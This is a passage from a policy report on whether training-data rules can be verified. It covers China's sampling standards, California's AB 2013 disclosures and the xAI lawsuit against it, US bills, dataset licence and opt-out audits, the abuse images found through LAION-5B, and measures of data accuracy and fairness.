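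The test also gives every kind of violation the same weight. A dataset could pass if 3 percent of its items were pirated books and the rest were harmless, although Article 7 bans infringement altogether. Neither standard defines an item, so a book and a short comment may each count as one, even though the book contributes far more tokens to training.

Reviewers' mistakes can affect the result more than chance does, and a larger sample would not correct them. If reviewers overlook a quarter of the prohibited items, a dataset in which 5 percent is prohibited would appear to contain 3.75 percent, and would pass about 81 percent of the time instead of 0.2 percent. Reviewers can recognise pornography fairly easily, but may have no way of telling whether a paragraph is copied, false or defamatory.

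### What the automated sample adds

The automated test has almost no sampling error, because 10 percent of a large dataset is an enormous sample. Its accuracy depends on the software. If the software detects a share s of the prohibited items and wrongly flags a share f of the acceptable ones, the share it flags is

p × s + (1 − p) × f

and the dataset passes if this is no more than 2 percent. Software that detects half of the prohibited items and never raises a false alarm would pass a dataset in which 3.9 percent is prohibited. Software that wrongly flags 2.1 percent of acceptable items would fail a dataset with nothing wrong in it.

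Providers build these tools themselves. SAMR's service standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and classifiers that cover all 31 risks. It doesn't set an error rate that the classifiers must meet.

Neither standard forbids a provider from using the same classifier for filtering and testing. If a provider does this, the test will find almost nothing, because the classifier has already removed everything it can recognise. The result would confirm that the provider ran the filter, but would not show how much the filter missed. The manual sample is a better check, because people may notice things that the classifier did not.

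### Rare items and checks that allow no failures

A sample that measures a common problem well can easily miss a rare one. The chance that n randomly chosen items include at least one of a kind that makes up a share p of the dataset is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 4,000 items has about a 33 percent chance of containing at least one example of something that occurs once in 10,000 items. The chance of it containing a particular dissertation from a dataset of a billion items is 4 in a million. The automated sample would have a 10 percent chance of including that dissertation, but the software checks for prohibited content, so it would be unlikely to flag it.

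The same arithmetic applies to the checks in which SAMR allows no failures. For personal information, assessors sample at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item that contains such information must have consent or another legal basis. A dataset would pass about 2 percent of the time if one item in 1,000 broke this rule, and about 67 percent of the time if one in 10,000 did. This check is stricter than the 96 percent mark, but at the 95 percent confidence level, a clean sample is still compatible with as many as about 750,000 violations in a billion items.

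The check on opt-outs is weaker. Providers must not collect pages whose owners have forbidden it, for instance through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Assessors take at least 1,000 items that the provider collected itself, check the collection records, and examine 100 of the items for opt-outs. If the owners of 1 percent of the collected pages had opted out, a sample of 100 would include none of those pages 37 percent of the time.

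### Records that connect data to training

Sampling a dataset cannot show that the developer trained on that dataset and nothing else, even with larger samples, perfect reviewers and better software.

A provider that draws its own samples can also cheat by discarding a failed sample and drawing a new one. A dataset with 4.5 percent prohibited items has about an even chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An authority could prevent this by having the provider fix the dataset in advance, through a commitment like those described in a later section, and then choosing the items itself. The 2025 standards include neither step.

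GB/T 45652 does require records that would make some lies harder to sustain. Providers must separate training data by batch and label the batches, so that the content can be traced. They must also attach source information to each sample:

- **Web pages:** the address of the page or of the sample itself.
- **Datasets from others:** the name of the dataset and of the organisation that supplied it.
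- **User data:** the name of the service and an identifier for the user.

To check these labels, assessors examine at least 1,000 samples for each type of source. A draft of the standard, SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), required only 100. Assessors also inspect system logs and equipment to see whether the provider separated the batches.

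These records are much more detailed than the EU's public summary, though the provider does not have to publish them. They would help with a complaint like that of Mestre, the biologist in the Claude transcript dispute. An inspector could search the labels for his user identifier instead of comparing his drafts with trillions of tokens. The search would miss any chats that the provider used without recording them, or whose labels it removed.

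User consent raises a similar problem. Under GB/T 45654, a user must be able to switch off training on their inputs within four clicks of the main screen, and assessors check that the displayed status changes. They also check authorisation records for a sample of the inputs used in training. But the provider supplies the list of those inputs, which might omit any used against a user's wishes.

The batch labels cover part of a training transcript, but GB/T 45652 does not require providers to save the rest, such as intermediate copies of the weights. When providers fine-tune on AI-generated data, the standard requires them to record the company whose service generated the data, the service's version, the time of collection and an identifier for the data. It does not require them to describe the data that company used to train its model.

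### Enforcement and new rules

It is uncertain how strictly the authorities will apply these rules. An introductory note to the English translation of SAMR's service standard, published in May 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expresses doubt that the authorities can enforce its more stringent measures. The note cites fierce competition in the Chinese AI industry and how quickly companies release new models. The standard calls for providers to repeat the safety assessment after each important update, so a company that updates its model every month could need a dozen assessments a year.

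According to the news report *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), the CAC also opened a consultation in December 2025 on separate draft rules for AI services that imitate human interaction. The draft would require providers to use datasets consistent with socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture, clean and label their training data, and prevent poisoning and tampering. To detect tampering, a provider would probably need to keep some kind of fingerprint of each dataset. A regulator could use the same fingerprint to detect changes by the provider, but only if it received the fingerprint before training began.

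## What do US laws and bills demand?

The broadest US requirement in force comes from a California law, AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. The United States has no equivalent of China's 4,000-item test. Members of Congress have proposed stricter disclosure, and one bill, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners demand a developer's training records. A 2025 presidential order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be politically neutral, but it concerns the models' answers much more than their data. State rules against biased AI mostly target decisions about people, such as hiring.

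None of these measures requires an official to compare what a developer reports with what it trained on.

### California's twelve items

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any generative AI system that a developer has released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022 and offers to Californians, free or paid. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for small companies or for models with public weights (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

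Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, covering at least the twelve items listed in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*. The table compares these items with the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* and in the disclosure at the end of a safety document by xAI (2025), the developer of the chatbot Grok.

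| Required item | OpenAI's answer | xAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Public internet data, third parties, users (except for Grok 1), contractors, internal data |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world | They support "truth-seeking" models and scientific discovery |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens |
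| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | No breakdown |
| Copyright, trademark or patent status | Some may be under copyright; some is in the public domain | Public-domain data, and data that xAI has "the necessary rights to use" |
| Purchased or licensed | Some comes through partners | Some was purchased or licensed |
| Personal information | Some data may include it | Data may incidentally include it |
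| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it | Data may incidentally include it |
| Cleaning or processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy | Yes, to prepare data for each kind of training |
| Collection period | About 2018 to the present | Various times since March 2023, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 | A starting month for each model |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

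Neither company names any datasets. Anthropic doesn't either, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The EU's template is more demanding because it requires the names of large public datasets and the most-scraped web domains.

An earlier, stricter version of California's rule required a "description of each dataset," according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. Lawmakers replaced this with the high-level summary because they recognised that a developer's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary. The firm doubts that one collective summary is enough. For example, a bare list of sources doesn't show who owned or supplied each dataset.

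### Answers that cannot be wrong

Many of these answers would be true of almost any large model. If a developer writes that its data "may include" personal information, nothing found in the data could contradict it. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes a clearer example, Anthropic's statement that its datasets may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in its sources. The law requires developers to say whether the information is there, which they could only determine by checking the data.

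xAI's answer on copyright is evasive in a different way. The question is whether the datasets include protected material. xAI replies that it has the rights it needs, which is a legal conclusion, and one that a developer relying on the fair use exception might also reach about books it never licensed.

Some answers are specific enough to compare with other documents. Anthropic's California document reports "billions of tokens," which Johnston considers too low by at least a factor of 10,000. Anthropic's later EU summary for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone. The two figures may cover different models, and 10 trillion is technically ten thousand billions, but someone who read only the California document would badly underestimate the scale.

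Johnston also found no mention of the books that Anthropic bought and scanned, although the company had hired an executive in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world." The EU summary does list "acquired physical texts." Comparing a company's disclosures under two laws is therefore an easy way to find omissions, though it can't reveal a source that the company left out of both.

Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card for the dates of data collection, but Johnston found no collection dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. He concludes that Anthropic's disclosure fails even the law's minimum requirements, though he considers it the most detailed of those he read.

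### Who could check a California summary

AB 2013 contains no penalty and no procedure for checking a summary. The attorney general would probably enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and court orders to stop a practice. Popular AI reports that California's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement as of January 2026.

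An official can tell from a developer's website if a summary is missing or skips a required item. To find out whether a summary is true, the attorney general could subpoena the developer's records as part of an investigation. But AB 2013 doesn't require developers to keep a training transcript, so the records might not show what data the model was trained on.

Outsiders have even less evidence. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge it extremely challenging to verify this kind of description from the trained model alone. Even when a model recites a passage, its source may remain unclear because the passage may appear in several datasets. Questioning a model can't show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the developer paid the workers who labelled it.

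Shen and colleagues suggest that consumers, data workers or vendors who know a report is inaccurate may have to push for verification. For instance, a company that sold a dataset to a developer could point to the contract if the developer's summary mentioned only public data.

They also argue that the information disclosure laws require often can't achieve what the laws promise. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs to look it up in the dataset, but AB 2013 gives her only a description of the dataset. Mestre, the biologist in the Claude transcript dispute, would learn equally little because Anthropic's disclosure, as Johnston quotes it, mentions "opted-in user contributions" without identifying the users.

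### xAI's trade-secret claim

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late December 2025. It argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

In a complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI describes its training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public." PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports xAI's argument that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it. This argument is plausible when the disclosure is the name of an obscure dataset, but much less plausible when it is only that a chatbot learned from the public internet.

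California replies that it asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI's own disclosure, dated 30 December 2025, supports the state's argument because it gives rivals almost nothing to copy. Sokhansanj similarly argues that if the attorney general accepts the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic as sufficient, xAI will struggle to show that compliance destroys trade secrets.

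Sokhansanj finds xAI's argument stronger when it objects that the law covers models released before the law existed. The loss of a secret is more likely to count as a taking if the owner could reasonably have expected to keep it, and a developer choosing data in 2022 had no such law to plan for. He contrasts AB 2013, which has no provision for redacting trade secrets, with SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced models, which lets developers redact them from what they publish. Redaction would protect developers, but it would also remove the details that are easiest to check, unless a regulator saw the full version.

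### The free-speech claim

The outcome of the speech claim may depend on which of three tests the courts apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to have a compelling reason for the law and to tailor the law closely to that reason. The intermediate test, from *Central Hudson*, requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, generally allows the government to require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

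On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) includes long extracts from the order. Bernal found that the disclosures are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, so he applied the intermediate test. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know, before relying on a model, whether it was trained on certain medical data. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from such information.

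The state's victory was only partial. Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win under the intermediate test, because later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use for important decisions. He rejected the vagueness claim for now, reasoning that the list of items makes "high-level summary" clear enough.

The state's two defences are in tension. A very general summary reveals no trade secrets, but a description such as "publicly available data" would hardly help the consumer in Bernal's medical example. A summary that named the medical datasets would be more useful and easier to verify, but it would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret argument.

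xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July 2026 several groups filed briefs supporting California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to "an ingredient label." The comparison supports a duty to disclose, but an inspector who doubts a food label can send the food to a laboratory. Nobody can do the same with a model's weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) for a relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

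The appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the law's list of required information is open-ended. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November. Developers must comply in the meantime, and the appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

### Federal disclosure bills

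Several bills in Congress would create national disclosure duties. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Adam Schiff introduced in the House in April 2024, would have required developers to notify the Register of Copyrights at least 30 days before releasing a model. The notice would have had to contain a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted works in the training data, and the Register would have published it in a database. Penalties would have started at $5,000. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

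Schiff, by then a senator, introduced the CLEAR Act with the Republican senator John Curtis in February 2026. Like his earlier proposal, it would require developers to tell the Register of Copyrights which copyrighted works they used.

The main practical difficulty is that copyright is automatic and covers most web pages and comments. A complete list of the protected works in a web archive could run to billions of entries, many without a known owner. A developer could list datasets instead, but authors would still have to find out whether a dataset contained their work. The Copyright Office could check that a notice had arrived and looked complete, but it would need access to the training data to know whether the notice was true.

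The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in December 2023, would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to set disclosure standards for widely used models. The standards would have covered the sources, size and composition of the training data, and information to help copyright owners enforce their rights. A breach would have counted as an unfair or deceptive practice, which the FTC can investigate by demanding documents. This bill also lapsed in January 2025, though it has had successors.

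The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. A future federal law would face the same free-speech objection as AB 2013, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states.

### Subpoenas for copyright owners

The TRAIN Act would give copyright owners a way to demand evidence. Senator Peter Welch first introduced it in November 2024 and again in July 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026. The procedure resembles one that US copyright law already provides for identifying people who share pirated files online:

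1. A copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on their work asks the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena, with a sworn declaration.
2. The developer must hand over copies of the owner's works that it used in training, or records sufficient to identify them.
3. If the developer doesn't comply, a court will presume that it copied the work, unless it proves otherwise.

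This goes further than any summary, because it concerns a particular work. It also partly addresses the trade-secret objection, since a novelist would receive records about her own novels rather than the developer's whole list of sources. Mestre could try it too, because copyright protects the text of his unpublished drafts, though not the discovery they describe.

But the developer would still run the search itself. A company that ignored the subpoena would face the presumption, while one that searched an incomplete list and honestly reported no match would appear to have complied. The owner would have no independent way to check whether the list was complete. Even a successful request would prove only copying, which the developer could still defend as fair use.

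The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) took a similar approach. Under the cited version, a copyright owner could sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater, if a developer did not give them the required list of materials.

OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California lawmakers that they shouldn't require developers to disclose to copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025). Gray pointed to OpenAI's growing cooperation with rightsholders, including a contract with the Associated Press. Such contracts help the organisations that sign them, but they don't help other authors find out whether their works were used.

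### Neutrality in federal purchasing

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that are ideologically neutral and that are truthful when users seek facts or analysis. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

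Both principles apply to what the model writes. Choices about training data matter only because they could slant its answers. A vendor could train on large amounts of partisan text and still comply if the model answered neutrally, and a carefully balanced dataset would not guarantee compliance.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. At a minimum, vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card (a short technical description). Agencies that need more may ask about a vendor's training methods and test results. A card may describe the training data in general terms, but the vendor doesn't have to hand over the dataset or prove that the description is accurate.

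The order addresses the trade-secret objection by directing agencies to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. Vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing, for example, their evaluations or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

An agency can check neutrality by asking the model the same political questions in different forms and comparing the answers. This avoids having to link a dataset to a set of weights, but officials must still decide what counts as a neutral answer. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. The rules apply to companies only as suppliers to the federal government.

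### State rules on bias

State rules on bias also tend to regulate results. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that lead to discrimination against protected groups. An applicant or regulator can look for a breach in hiring records without knowing how the software was trained.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including data used to develop or customise a system for a particular employer. An investigator could use this rule to examine a staffing firm's fine-tuning data, but the firm, like the bank in the EU loan-scoring example, would not have the original model's training data.

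Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have gone further. It would have required developers of systems for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to give business customers a summary of the training data and an explanation of how they had checked it for possible bias. The attorney general could have demanded this documentation, but would have had no express right to the dataset.

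Those duties never took effect. Lawmakers postponed them to 30 June 2026, xAI sued over the act in April, and in May the state replaced it with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and focuses on telling people about automated decisions and explaining unfavourable ones. Developers must still give their customers descriptions of the categories of training data, but customers will have few ways to check them.

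In a December 2025 order, the president criticised Colorado's act by name and set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. xAI makes the same argument against California's AB 2013, and the law firm Davis+Gilbert warned that the order could lead to a federal challenge to that law. The order can't overturn a state law by itself; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

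## Could "lawful", "accurate" and "unbiased" be tested if the whole dataset were open?

If a developer gave a regulator every record it had trained on, with proof that nothing was missing, a computer could settle some questions, such as whether the data includes a known illegal image. But the records alone would rarely show whether the developer had copied them lawfully, because that depends on where, when and why it copied each item, and on what terms. The regulator could check accuracy only after deciding what counts as an error, and bias only after someone had chosen a population and a measure.

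### Why a file doesn't show whether it is lawful

In the second half of 2021, the German non-profit association LAION downloaded a preview of a photograph from a stock agency's website while building LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned links to images. It used software to check that each caption matched its picture. The photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION. The agency's site had prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like," according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release.

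Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed his claim in December 2025. It held that LAION could rely on the copyright exception for scientific research and, because the agency's opt-out wasn't machine-readable, on the general exception for text and data mining. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court tied its finding on the opt-out to the date of the copying. Machines must be able to interpret an opt-out, and in 2021 they could not interpret a notice in ordinary language like the agency's. Today's language models can, so the same notice might protect a photograph copied this year.

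A link and a caption don't show what the agency's terms were in 2021 or why LAION downloaded the picture. The reason matters because a company that copied the picture for a commercial product could not have used the research exception.

The law itself is also unsettled. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal in September 2026 and will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reported after the hearing that the judges might first have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

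A Munich court has read the mining exception more narrowly than the Hamburg court, which saw no reason to exclude AI training. In a November 2025 ruling against OpenAI (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the Munich court held that the exception covers copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not those it makes while training the model. If that reading is right, a developer could lawfully copy a text into a dataset and still break the law by training on it.

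Whether copying is lawful can also depend on the country. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) shows that EU countries have written the same opt-out rule into national law in different words. German law recognises an opt-out for online works only in machine-readable form, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law sets no form. In the United States, a court would instead ask whether the copying was fair use.

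### Opt-outs that change after the copying

A checker can recover some of the missing facts from archives. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to trace the permissions of 14,000 web domains from January 2016 to April 2024. The domains had supplied text to the open training datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma.

In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens in these datasets came from sites whose robots.txt file completely blocked at least one AI developer's or web archive's crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 percent. For the largest sources, it rose from less than 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent within a year. Terms of service were more restrictive, limiting the use of about 45 percent of the tokens in C4.

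These figures describe what site owners wanted in 2024, but C4 consists of pages from April 2019. A checker who compared C4 with current robots.txt files would flag many pages that were open to crawlers when they were copied. A fair check needs the date each page was copied and an archived robots.txt file from about that date, which the Wayback Machine does not always have.

Even the right robots.txt file can fail to show what a website's owner intended. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5 percent of websites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names Anthropic does not recognise, but not its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. An automated check would treat ClaudeBot as allowed on these sites, although a person reading the file would probably conclude that the owner wanted to keep Anthropic out.

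The owner may not have chosen to opt out. In October 2026 Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries and found that 3.82 percent of the Czech ones opted out of AI training. A default setting on Shoptet, a platform for online shops, accounted for 78 percent of those opt-outs. Archived copies show that the setting reached most of the sampled shops between August and September 2026. It might therefore be lawful to train on a product description copied in early August but not on an identical one copied in late September. The law is unclear on whether a platform's default counts as the rightsholder's decision.

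### Licences that are missing or wrong

A licence seems easier to check than an opt-out, because a dataset's creator can attach it to the data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit by a group of AI researchers and lawyers, tested how reliable such labels are. It covered 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning, in 44 collections that experts had chosen because developers use them widely. Reviewers searched for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. They then compared their results with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three websites where developers find datasets.

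The websites listed no licence for 69 to 72 percent of the datasets. The reviewers found licences for many of these, but still found none for 570 datasets (30.7 percent).

The audit also reports an error rate of more than 50 percent. This rate overlaps with the omission rate, because it includes missing licences where the reviewers found a licence. On Hugging Face, 65 percent of the labels disagreed with the reviewers' findings, but about three-quarters of these disagreements were omissions.

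A company might rely on a label that permits commercial use. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The reviewers agreed about 176 of them, found no licence for 164, and found that the other 122 allowed only non-commercial or academic use. A program that checked only the labels would have approved those 122 datasets against their creators' terms, although some cases are debatable because the audit treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence.

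The websites may have corrected many labels since 2023, and the audit did not cover pretraining data. It also recorded the licences that creators reported, without establishing that the creators had the right to grant them. Even a correct label therefore doesn't prove that the data is lawful. For example, someone who writes questions about scraped news articles can license the questions, but usually not the articles.

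### Known abuse images in LAION-5B

Child sexual abuse images are an exception to much of this because they are illegal almost everywhere, whatever the licence or purpose. A checker who finds a known image therefore rarely needs to ask how it got into the dataset.

In December 2023 researchers reported that they had found images of child abuse through LAION-5B, which developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they did this without viewing the images, using software that computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with child protection organisations' databases of fingerprints from known abuse images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that they found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations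 validated 1,008.

The researchers could do this without LAION's cooperation because the dataset was public. A random sample of 4,000 items, as in China's manual test, would have contained one of the suspected images only about 0.2 percent of the time. Fingerprints made it possible to find such rare images, but only those already in the databases, so a dataset with no matches could still contain new abuse images.

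LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, prepared with the Stanford group and child protection organisations (LAION, 2024). It had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report, though many of them were probably already dead. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* explains that anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete the same links.

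Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. The company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion that month, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

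A company can run the same check on secret data. In 2025, Amazon scanned its training data and made hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected abuse material to the US clearing house, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). It removed the material before training, but said it could not provide further details of the material's source, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The Stanford researchers could pass on the address of each image so that others could take it down, which they could not have done with a dataset that lacked source records, even an open one.

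### Three meanings of "accurate"

Suppose a web page states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a developer copies it word for word and labels it "geography." The copy is faithful and the label is correct, but the statement is false. A legal requirement that data be accurate could apply to the copy, the label or the statement.

Faithful copying is the easiest to test. A program can compare each record with its source if the source still exists and hasn't changed. Checking scanned books would require access to the physical copies.

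Checking labels takes more judgement. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten widely used test sets, the labelled examples developers use to measure their models. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and people then checked them. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. The true share could be higher because people checked only the flagged labels.

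If test sets that researchers have studied for years contain this many errors, an ordinary training set is unlikely to have none. This helps explain why Article 10 of the EU's AI Act asks for error-free data only "to the best extent possible." An error rate also doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. Removing or correcting the wrong labels left the ranking of the models unchanged, but a few mislabelled scans in a medical dataset could be dangerous. For some labels, such as whether a comment is insulting, competent reviewers will disagree about the correct answer.

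Accuracy is the hardest to check. Someone would have to compare each statement with evidence, and some true statements later become false. "Adam Schiff is a member of the House" was true when he introduced his 2024 copyright bill there, but he has since become a senator.

A developer may also need false statements in the training data. A model that had never encountered a conspiracy theory would be poor at recognising or rebutting one. Novels are full of untrue statements, and histories of medicine describe treatments that don't work. In fine-tuning, developers often use pairs of good and bad answers to train a model to favour the good ones, and a bad answer may be bad because it is false.

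A more sensible rule would target false statements that the data presents as true. A checker would then have to read the context, because the same sentence about a miracle cure could come from an advertisement or from an article debunking the cure.

### Representative of whom?

A dataset is representative of a population if each group's share of the data is close to its share of the population. For every group g, this means

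|q_g − p_g| ≤ ε

where q_g is the group's share of the data, p_g is its share of the population, and ε is the largest gap that the regulator will accept. A computer can do the subtraction once the regulator has named the population, the groups and ε, provided that the records show who belongs to which group.

The choice of population can determine the result. A set of job applications, half from group A and half from group B, is representative of a city where each group makes up half of the workforce, but not of a country where group B makes up 20 percent, unless ε is very large.

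For a language model, even the population is harder to define. It could be everyone who speaks a language, everyone who writes online or everyone who will use the model. Mahari and colleagues scored countries. For each language in a country, they multiplied the share of people who speak it by the number of datasets that contain it, then added up the results. If 60 percent of a country's people speak a language found in 50 datasets, and the rest speak one found in 5, the country scores 32.

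English-speaking and Western European countries scored highest, while much of Asia, Africa and South America scored poorly. The measure is useful for showing broad gaps, but it counts a dataset with ten sentences in Basque the same as one written entirely in Basque. A developer could therefore raise a country's score with very little text.

### One dataset, two verdicts

A representative dataset can still record unfair decisions. Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, and two common ones are:

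- **Demographic parity:** each group has the same rate of favourable decisions.
- **Equal opportunity:** qualified people in each group have the same rate of favourable decisions.

Suppose an employer wants to train a recruitment tool on 200 past applications. It invited only qualified people to interview:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
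| Invited to interview | 30 | 15 |
| Share of all applicants invited | 30 percent | 15 percent |
| Share of qualified applicants invited | 50 percent | 50 percent |

The dataset satisfies equal opportunity, because half of the qualified applicants in each group got an interview. It fails demographic parity, because applicants in group A were twice as likely to get one.

The employer could not have avoided this by making fairer choices from the same pool. If it had invited 30 people from each group, it would have achieved demographic parity, but it would have invited every qualified applicant in group B and only half of those in group A. When an employer invites only qualified people, the share of applicants it invites is

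s = b × t

where b is the share of applicants who are qualified and t is the share of qualified applicants who get an invitation. If b differs between the groups, s and t can't both be equal, except where the employer invites nobody.

Equal opportunity also depends on who counts as qualified. If the employer required ten years of unbroken employment, people who had taken time off to care for children would count as unqualified, and the measure would not detect any unfairness to them. A regulator who thinks the qualifications themselves reflect past discrimination might reasonably prefer demographic parity.

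### Why balanced data can produce a biased model

Even if the employer finds a dataset that passes both tests, the model may still be biased. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), a paper on gender bias in image recognition, suggests this in its title.

One reason is that a model learns from patterns that don't show up in the totals. Half of the successful applicants in a balanced dataset may be women, but if most of those women were accountants, the model could learn to favour women in accounting and men everywhere else. An auditor could check for this imbalance by counting men and women within each occupation, but there are far too many combinations of occupation, age, education and other characteristics to balance them all.

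The data may also be more informative about one group than another. If school grades predict job performance well for people educated locally but poorly for immigrants, a model that relies on grades will make more mistakes about immigrants, however many of them are in the data.

A model can also keep biases from earlier training. An employer might fine-tune a general-purpose model on a few thousand balanced applications, but the model has already been trained on trillions of tokens of other text. If that text associated nurses with women and engineers with men, some of that association may remain after fine-tuning. A regulator who wants fair decisions therefore needs to test the finished system too. The Illinois rule on hiring makes this possible because it focuses on results.

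### How synthetic data hides its origin

In an earlier example, one model learned from user chats and wrote practice problems for another. If the first model had learned from pirated physics textbooks instead, someone checking the second model's entire dataset would see only the problems. These might be correct, well written and free of any sentence from the textbooks, so a search for the books would find nothing. The books would be in the first model's training data, which the checker doesn't have.

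Developers already use synthetic data whose terms of use are easy to lose track of. Mahari and colleagues found that about 12 percent of the datasets in their audit included annotations by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms then prohibited customers from using outputs to develop competing models. The audit cites WizardCoder, which its developers licensed for commercial use even though they had trained it on OpenAI outputs whose terms ruled that out. It is unclear whether such terms bind someone who only downloads a dataset that an OpenAI customer made. As developers combine and repackage datasets, the documentation also tends to omit the original sources.

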